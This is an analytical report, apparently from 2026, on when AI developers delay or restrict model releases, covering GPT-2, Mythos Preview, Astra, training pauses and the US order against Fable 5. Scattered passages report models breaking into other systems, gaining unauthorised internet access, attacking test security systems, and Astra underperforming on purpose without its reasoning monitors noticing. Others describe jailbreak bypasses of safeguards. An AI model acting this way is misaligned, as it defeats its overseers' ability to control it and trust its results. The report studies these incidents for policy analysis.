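In the second case, attackers and the public can both use the rival's model from the third week. The other four weeks of delay mainly hurt the developer, which loses customers. The rival's release reduces the net gain from the delay by two-thirds, but the delay still benefits the public. The developer could also release its own model as soon as the rival did. The chance that a rival might release soon is therefore a better reason to end a delay early than to avoid starting one.

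In the third case, the delay postpones the six weeks of harm without reducing it, because defenders can't begin their repairs until the release. Delaying for longer than the repairs take is also wasteful, since a seventh week would prevent no harm and the public would lose another 4 units.

In practice, a developer knows none of these quantities well:

- **Harm per week.** Trials can estimate how many more people would succeed at an attack, but not how many would try or how much damage they would do.
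- **Repair time.** A large software company may fix a flaw in days, while a small shop may not install the fix for years. "Until defenders catch up" is therefore a different date for every target.
- **The rival's release date.** Companies keep their plans secret, and a rival may also decide to wait.
- **Public benefit.** Most users already have last month's model, so they lose only the improvement. Counting the whole value of the new model would be the same mistake as counting all of its risk instead of its marginal risk.

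Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how many hours of saved office work are worth one hospital's data.

### How much proof to ask for

The developer may not be sure that the model would add any harm. With early access for defenders and no rival, the six-week delay averts 60 units of harm if the harm is real, and loses 24 units of benefit whether or not it is. The delay therefore breaks even at a 40% chance that the harm is real. At a 20% chance, it averts only 12 units on average, so the developer should release the model.

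If the possible harm is much larger, a delay can be justified even when the harm is unlikely. At 1,000 units a week, the delay breaks even at a probability of 0.4%. This is the best argument for acting before there is proof, particularly when nobody could undo the harm. *Radical Optionality* describes the precautionary principle as saying that governments should act decisively when risks could be catastrophic. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted a limited version of it by adding safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous.

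There is also a practical reason to make developers show that a model is safe enough. Before release, only the developer and the people it chooses can test the model, so outsiders can hardly prove that it's dangerous.

Some people, including Kapoor and colleagues in their six-step procedure, want evidence of added risk before a release is delayed. They can reply that precaution has no natural limit, because almost anyone can imagine a 0.4% chance of disaster and no test can exclude it. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

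Amodei used to make a similar argument about laws. In a June 2026 essay, he explained that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 because rules written too early might create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Companies would disclose their tests and serious incidents, and legislators could then use that evidence to write more precise rules. But by June 2026 he was also calling for mandatory tests for risks including hacking and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

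Waiting for evidence may not make the risk clear. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests no longer show that the risk is low but don't show that it is high. The company found that this uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

The burden of proof should probably depend on whether anyone can reverse the decision. For a hosted model whose likely misuse is ordinary crime, critics should have to show some added risk before asking for a long delay, because the developer can watch what happens and respond. For an open-weight model that might help someone start a pandemic, the developer should have to make the case for release. In both cases, people who want a delay should be able to describe a specific way the model could do harm and name a result or date that would end the delay, because otherwise it could go on forever.

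### Strengthening defences instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would focus mainly on defences outside the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a model often lacks the information to determine how someone will use its output. The text of a persuasive email may look the same whether it is honest marketing or the start of a fraud. An email provider can see more context, such as a suspicious link or thousands of identical messages, and can block the fraud whether or not a model wrote the email.

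They also consider it fragile to rely on limiting powerful models to a few groups, because a single leak or uncooperative developer can defeat the policy. Better defences, by contrast, work against every attacker, including one running an open-weight model at home, and also protect people against attacks that involve no AI.

This argument is strong for fraud and for much hacking, where companies can often improve their defences quickly. It is weaker for biology, because better ventilation in public buildings or a new vaccine can take years. Even in hacking, some defenders are slow, and they may need the new model to find flaws in their own systems.

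In the invented example, delay works best when combined with repairs. Delay without repairs has no benefit, and releasing the model to everyone at once lets attackers do 60 units of harm before the repairs are finished. The disagreement is mainly about long restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives little support to keeping a hacking model from the public for a year, but it fits quite well with giving defenders a few weeks' head start.

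### Anthropic drops its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it was supposed to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, removed that promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic likewise argued in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

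Anthropic also thought it might be unable to keep some of its older promises on its own. One level of security it cited, meant to stop the most capable government hackers from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" according to RAND. GovAI's analysis of the change notes that a promise to pause can also discourage a company from admitting that its model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. According to GovAI, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. But Anthropic had let people think the promise was binding. GovAI researchers Williams and Freund worried at first that weakening the policy would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They eventually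 concluded that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
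| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. A model could therefore give novices a lot of help with biological weapons without triggering either promise to delay, although Anthropic's separate promise to keep its existing safeguards would still apply.

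If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. The company must also publish its reasoning and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if other models already pose much the same risk. This disclosure makes the argument easier to criticise but doesn't stop a release.

Anthropic still decided to delay models in November, after dropping the promise. But it can now give up a delay without breaking its word, so outsiders have less reason to count on the next one.

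### The Center for AI Safety's criticism

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

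It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February change quietly, since it announced the change in a public post and explained its reasons. The rest of the criticism is harder to dismiss, because a company that attracts customers, staff and investors partly through its reputation for caution has a strong incentive to decide that caution no longer requires it to stop.

The statement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but its signers agree much less about delay. They include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to dangerous AI development; Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster progress; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The statement therefore doesn't show that its signers want Anthropic to hold back its next model.

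### When a rival justifies a release

Anthropic's argument about competitors is correct when attackers can easily get the same help from a model that is already public, because withholding another model then prevents little harm. In the invented example, this is the case from the third week on.

A rival's model is a much weaker argument against delay when the rival hasn't released it yet. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same week. If both wait six weeks while defenders make their repairs, the public is 36 units better off. But if only one waits, it loses 5 units of profit to the other and prevents no harm. Each company therefore earns more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both release and the public loses the 36-unit benefit.

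Each company can say afterwards that the other would have released anyway. That may be true, but only because the other company reasoned the same way. If one of them was willing to wait, the other's release caused all of the harm that waiting would have prevented.

Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument, saying that a responsible developer needs to stay near the front of the field to do safety research and influence the industry. This reasoning could justify almost any release, because it would apply equally to a model ten times as dangerous. It therefore needs a limit on the risk a company may accept to stay near the front.

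It also matters how much influence a company would lose by delaying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. This is a plausible way for one company to improve the others, and he thinks it works best for the leader but still works for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cites this last point against him, arguing that a company that can still influence its rivals from second place has less reason to race for first. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to destroy such influence, though a delay of a year might.

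### Pauses that bind every developer

If every developer had to wait, the two companies in the example could get the 36 units without either losing customers to the other. Amodei now supports laws that could impose such a wait. In his November essay he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. He also proposes that the government should be able to block releases, training and internal use when the risk to the public is unacceptable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He wants a clear administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

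He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This would slow the use of AI to develop AI, but it wouldn't protect anyone from misuse unless the company also kept the model from the public.

Amodei would rather block models that lack adequate safeguards than limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, because a company whose model was blocked could get back to work sooner by making it safer. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers the limit on computing power. He supports giving the government the power to block models, but he expects unavoidable disputes about when to use it because the risks are so hard to measure. The trials of uplift support him on this point, since an official ruling on a biology model in 2026 would have had the same ambiguous evidence as its developer.

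Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has worked out what "pacing" AI would mean or how to enforce it, and that politicians will rush to adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei shape the rules at all, since his company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A pause that holds every company in place does benefit the leading one. That is a good reason for someone else to decide when a pause starts and ends, but it doesn't show that pauses are a bad idea.

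The companies could try to agree on a delay among themselves, but they might be sued for it. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. They claim that the agreement broke antitrust law and would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of their case relies on the fact that the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his September essay.

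According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. But a company that waits alone may lose customers, and a law takes time to pass. Even if the suit fails, it may make lawyers nervous about the quickest kind of coordination, a call between two companies that both want to wait six weeks. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least make them possible.

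An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Closed models are far enough ahead of China's open-weight models in hacking that a six-week pause would end well before the open-weight models caught up. After a year-long pause, though, attackers could probably download an equivalent model. For longer pauses, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe uses of AI. Because the two governments don't trust each other, each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

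## Releases that developers held back, from GPT-2 to Astra

In February 2019, long before any model could break into a network, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but said it would not publish the full version yet. The model could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of mostly coherent English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

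OpenAI had little evidence of the misuse risk beyond GPT-2's own writing. The samples were fluent enough to worry its staff, but nobody had tested whether a propagandist would get more done with GPT-2 than without it. OpenAI said it wasn't sure that holding the model back was the right decision and called the decision an experiment.

### GPT-2 comes out in four sizes

Publishing GPT-2 meant publishing its weights, which OpenAI could never take back. It therefore released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. Meanwhile it gave several universities early access so that they could study the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news articles written by the three largest versions:

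| Release | Parameters | Average credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not tested |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version already public, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, and it had the usual problem that the baseline moves with each release. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May.

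Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a program that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but thought this was too low to rely on the program alone. But when OpenAI looked for misuse of the smaller versions, it found some talk of using them for spam and no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

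OpenAI also lost control of when a model like GPT-2 became available. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing to train. Anyone could download it during the last two or three months of OpenAI's delay.

People still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. No flood of fake news followed the November release, and the model's writing now looks clumsy next to that of any free chatbot. This is good evidence that the full model added little harm, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was wrong to wait. OpenAI couldn't have known in February how the release would turn out, and few people lost much by using a smaller version for nine months. However, the delay kept outside researchers from checking OpenAI's results on the full model.

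The uses that OpenAI feared did arrive, but with later models, as the influence campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report show.

The GPT-2 case is also less useful for understanding the delays of 2026 than its frequent mention suggests. OpenAI had to imagine in 2019 how somebody might use fluent text to cause harm, whereas developers in 2026 had working attack code that their models had written.

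### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it held back GPT-2. Seven years later his company, Anthropic, decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its tests had shown that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon confirmed much of this in tests on practice networks.

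In April 2026 Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. Companies and volunteers who weren't selected had to use older models.

Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, by Fasano and colleagues' count, though older models might have found many of them too. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and customers install the update. The number of systems repaired and updated would be the best measure of what the project achieved, but it is much harder to collect.

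According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Only two months passed between the April announcement and the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June, so he was presumably counting from about February, when Anthropic had the model but hadn't announced it.

The June release ended the delay for most uses but not for hacking, because Fable 5 had classifiers and only selected organisations got Mythos 5. A security engineer outside the programme was still waiting in June, even though an accountant could use nearly all of Fable 5's abilities. This arrangement suits a model whose danger is mostly in one subject.

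Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models up to August, but its monitoring had gaps. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering. Claude records whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. In tests on Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

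The method also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because misuse covers much more than hacking. But it means a developer can release a model, see few problems for a while and be wrong about how people are using it.

The defenders' head start ended in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new practice networks. Organisations that joined Project Glasswing at the beginning therefore had about seven months before attackers could download a model of similar ability.

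### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI spoke publicly about Astra much earlier in the process than Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

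Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required. OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on Astra, tightened security around the weights, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

The company then spent three and a half weeks testing its suspicion. To avoid memorised answers, it built a new exploit-writing test using flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. According to OpenAI, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less text.

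During this test Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have memorised those, so finding them is better evidence of skill than any score on known flaws.

OpenAI's experts next tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. In the browser, the model combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that took effect when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained complete control of the machine. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

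This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though it doesn't match the threshold's exact wording. The definition refers to "many" protected systems and attacks "without human intervention". OpenAI described a couple of targets in detail, and experts led those assessments, so an outsider can't tell how much the experts contributed. The company evidently judged from all the results together. GPT-6 Astra was later able to take over the hardest of AISI's practice networks, which supports that judgement.

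OpenAI tested Astra with the access it planned to give approved defenders, without the public version's restrictions. This was the right way to judge how dangerous the model was, but the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the rating. It could release the model so soon because it had begun strengthening the safeguards in August.

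### What the four weeks bought

OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra 27 days before releasing it. The company had not given a release date beforehand, so nobody outside it knows how much of that time was delay.

The clearest improvement was in Astra's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests disguised as jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

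How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a request that gets past the model's refusals still has to get past OpenAI's classifiers. Repeated attempts may also attract attention. OpenAI says that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky, and that it monitors these users across more than one conversation.

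The 91.5% figure comes from OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, and attackers will look for ones that aren't in it. Like any refusal rate, it also doesn't measure residual uplift.

OpenAI first released Astra to selected organisations, the members of its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities, with more defenders to be added later.

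Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's rollout with the restricted release of Mythos, since in both cases businesses could look for flaws before the public got the model. But the difference in timing matters a great deal, because a few days is long enough for a large software company to repair one urgent flaw but far too short for thousands of customers to install the repair. Defenders using Astra got most of their advantage from the continuing limits on everyone else's access to its hacking abilities, and only a little from getting the model first.

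OpenAI warned that those limits might also slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A business trying to repair its systems might get less help from Astra than the model could give. OpenAI said it planned to reduce this friction over time, which suggests that it deliberately made the safeguards too strict at first. Starting with strict safeguards is sensible for a hosted model, because the company can relax them more easily than it can undo a break-in.

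The release also revealed a problem for future tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this only when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor.

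Astra scored high, so the possibility of deliberate underperformance didn't cast doubt on its rating. But if a later model scores low, OpenAI will find it harder to be sure that the score reflects the model's full ability.

### Pauses over what models did by themselves

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was separate from the delay of Astra's release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the company's first halt to parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the incident in which its models broke into another company's systems.

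The measures show that OpenAI was mainly worried about what models might do inside its own research clusters. They would have had little effect on a criminal using ChatGPT. OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped models in those clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case which work could resume. It separated risky work from the internet and set up monitors to look for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

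OpenAI kept the largest training run on hold until August 28, by which time it had decided what security such a run required. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the Critical rating.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging for anyone who runs Astra on a company network. But a model that reliably stays within its instructions could be just as useful to a criminal who writes them, so the result can't replace the jailbreak tests as evidence about misuse.

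Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. It also briefly stopped its own tests and suspended the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September 1.

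OpenAI's reasons for its next delay are less clear. In late September it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* gave the reason as "safety concerns", which could mean misuse by customers or difficulty controlling the model. OpenAI has since said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Because the dates fit, the postponement was probably more about control than misuse, but the two decisions may have had different causes.

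OpenAI's remedy for the September incident was to cut frontier training off from the live internet, which does nothing about misuse by customers.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had also been delaying work, but news reports differed on what was delayed. Ortutay (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its latest model over safety concerns. Eadicicco (2026) reported that it was pausing the release of advanced models to improve safety. Johnson reported that Anthropic had delayed a model's release and limited employees' use of it, and that the delay would last six weeks.

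All three had some basis in Amodei's essay, which describes three different decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training in full, and Johnson quotes the passage on the other two decisions.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment |
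| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | He gave no length | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The six weeks therefore apply to a model that didn't exist yet, so nobody could misuse it. The model will presumably come out later as a result, but calling this a six-week delay of a release is wrong.

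Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developer intends, so the alignment part of the reason concerns unauthorised actions by the model. Protecting the weights has more to do with misuse, because anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The decision to pause releases bears most directly on misuse. Anthropic had tested its safeguards and found that they were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. But Amodei didn't say in that passage which launches were delayed, what the standard was or how far short the classifiers fell. An outsider can't tell from it how serious a danger Anthropic avoided.

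Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They were to repair flaws in Anthropic's systems, build more restricted computing clusters, clean up training data and replace some outside software with the company's own. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

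Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay. Lifland thinks the delay will matter much less. His group's model of AI progress predicts that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. They may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company that launches its next product six weeks late can keep learning how to build the one after it in the meantime.

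Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's promises, which attracted less attention. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this consistently while AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

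One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The staff transfers make a purely cosmetic pause less likely, but outsiders can't check what Anthropic's schedule would otherwise have been, or what OpenAI's would have been for Astra.

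Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. In early December it was too soon to know whether Anthropic would have to, or what the delay had achieved.

### Why no trial with people decided these delays

Developers had quite different kinds of evidence when they made these decisions:

| Decision | Main evidence | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | Samples of its writing | Misuse |
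| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Tests of its hacking ability | Misuse |
| Delay of Astra's release | Tests of its hacking ability and safeguards | Misuse and unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI's training pause in August | A real break-in by its models, and early tests of Astra | Mostly unauthorised actions |
| Postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly the research model's internet access | Probably unauthorised actions |
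| Anthropic's pause in releases | Tests of its misuse classifiers | Misuse |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | A decision to raise its standards, with no incident | Theft of the weights and unauthorised actions |

No developer in these cases publicly gave an uplift trial as its reason for waiting. OpenAI's account of how it rated Astra, for instance, describes automated tests and expert assessments, but no comparison of people with and without the model.

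In the Cornell surveys of GPT-2, readers judged whether the model's articles were believable. The surveys did not test whether the model could help a propagandist write more or better articles, and their results counted in favour of release. Anthropic reported a trial with 33 people alongside Mythos Preview, but the trial was about biology, and the company restricted the model because of the risk of hacking.

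Anthropic's small planning trial contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, but the company released the model with those safeguards rather than holding it back.

The lack of a trial with novices isn't a serious gap for Mythos Preview and Astra. If a model can find an unknown flaw and write the attack code largely by itself, a developer doesn't need a trial to know that it could help a novice. A trial might have shown how many novices would manage to use the model, but it would hardly have helped to decide whether some precautions were necessary.

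A trial with novices would have been more useful for the decisions about safeguards. OpenAI knew that 8.5% of its test jailbreaks got past Astra's refusals, and Anthropic knew that its classifiers fell short of its standard. Neither finding measures how much further a novice would get in an attack with the public version than with the previous year's models.

Lack of time is a good excuse for not running a trial in biology, but a weaker one in hacking. RAND gave its participants eight hours, so a company that had already recruited volunteers could run a similar trial during a six-week delay. Half the volunteers could use the new model with its safeguards on, and the other half could use the best model already public. A small trial might miss a modest difference between the groups, but it could reveal a large one before the release.

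## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The developers made all of those decisions themselves, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's public release.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected cyberdefenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models,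 not only Anthropic's.

At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued instead, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

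Lutnick let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

### What Amazon's researchers demonstrated

The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass.

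Anthropic later published the results of its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weakest, could write the same demonstration code.

By this argument, the bypass added no marginal risk. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others read the evidence the same way. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* described the abilities in the report as not cutting-edge.

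Anthropic's tests establish what the demonstration added, but they leave open whether the bypass could have added more. According to Moussouris, the test software contained publicly known flaws and some that the researchers had planted. Such flaws make the answers easy to check, but finding them doesn't show whether the model would also have revealed a serious flaw that nobody knew about.

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws. Any recent model can find 80 of them, and only Mythos 5 can find the other 20. If the bypass works only for the 80 easy flaws, it adds no risk. If it works for all 100, an attacker gains 20 flaws that no other public model can find. A demonstration with five easy flaws would look the same in both cases, but trying the bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would tell them apart. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its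 announcement doesn't describe such a test.

### The government's case

Some officials described a much more serious bypass. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If this account was true, tests of weaker models on a few easy flaws were irrelevant. But these officials gave no public evidence for it, and it doesn't match the published descriptions of Amazon's report.

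An official made a better argument to Axios, saying that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This argument also concerns marginal risk, but it compares the whole model with its rivals. If their safeguards failed completely, GPT-5.5 would give users its own abilities, but Fable 5 would give them those of Mythos 5. An official who sees one successful bypass may reasonably worry about the next, even if the first produced nothing valuable.

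Other models were already catching up with Mythos, at least at finding flaws. A security firm had reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that the firm seemed to mean only that GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's tests hardly address this risk. The government also worried that China could copy the model by training another one on its answers, a risk described in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Both worries are sensible for a very capable model. But Anthropic already tried to keep out users in hostile countries, and the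 order also shut out allies and the company's own engineers.

Officials objected to Anthropic's behaviour as well as its model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official quoted by IAPP called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Sacks said Amodei had refused to act. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and another told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take the model down.

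Outsiders can't tell who is right about the phone calls. The company's attitude matters somewhat, because a government that can't examine every bypass in an afternoon has to rely on the developer to investigate quickly. But a dismissive answer on the phone isn't evidence that a model gives attackers uplift.

The government already distrusted Anthropic before Amazon's warning. The two had fought over military use of Claude, and officials were unhappy about how widely Anthropic was sharing Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 and told officials only later. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

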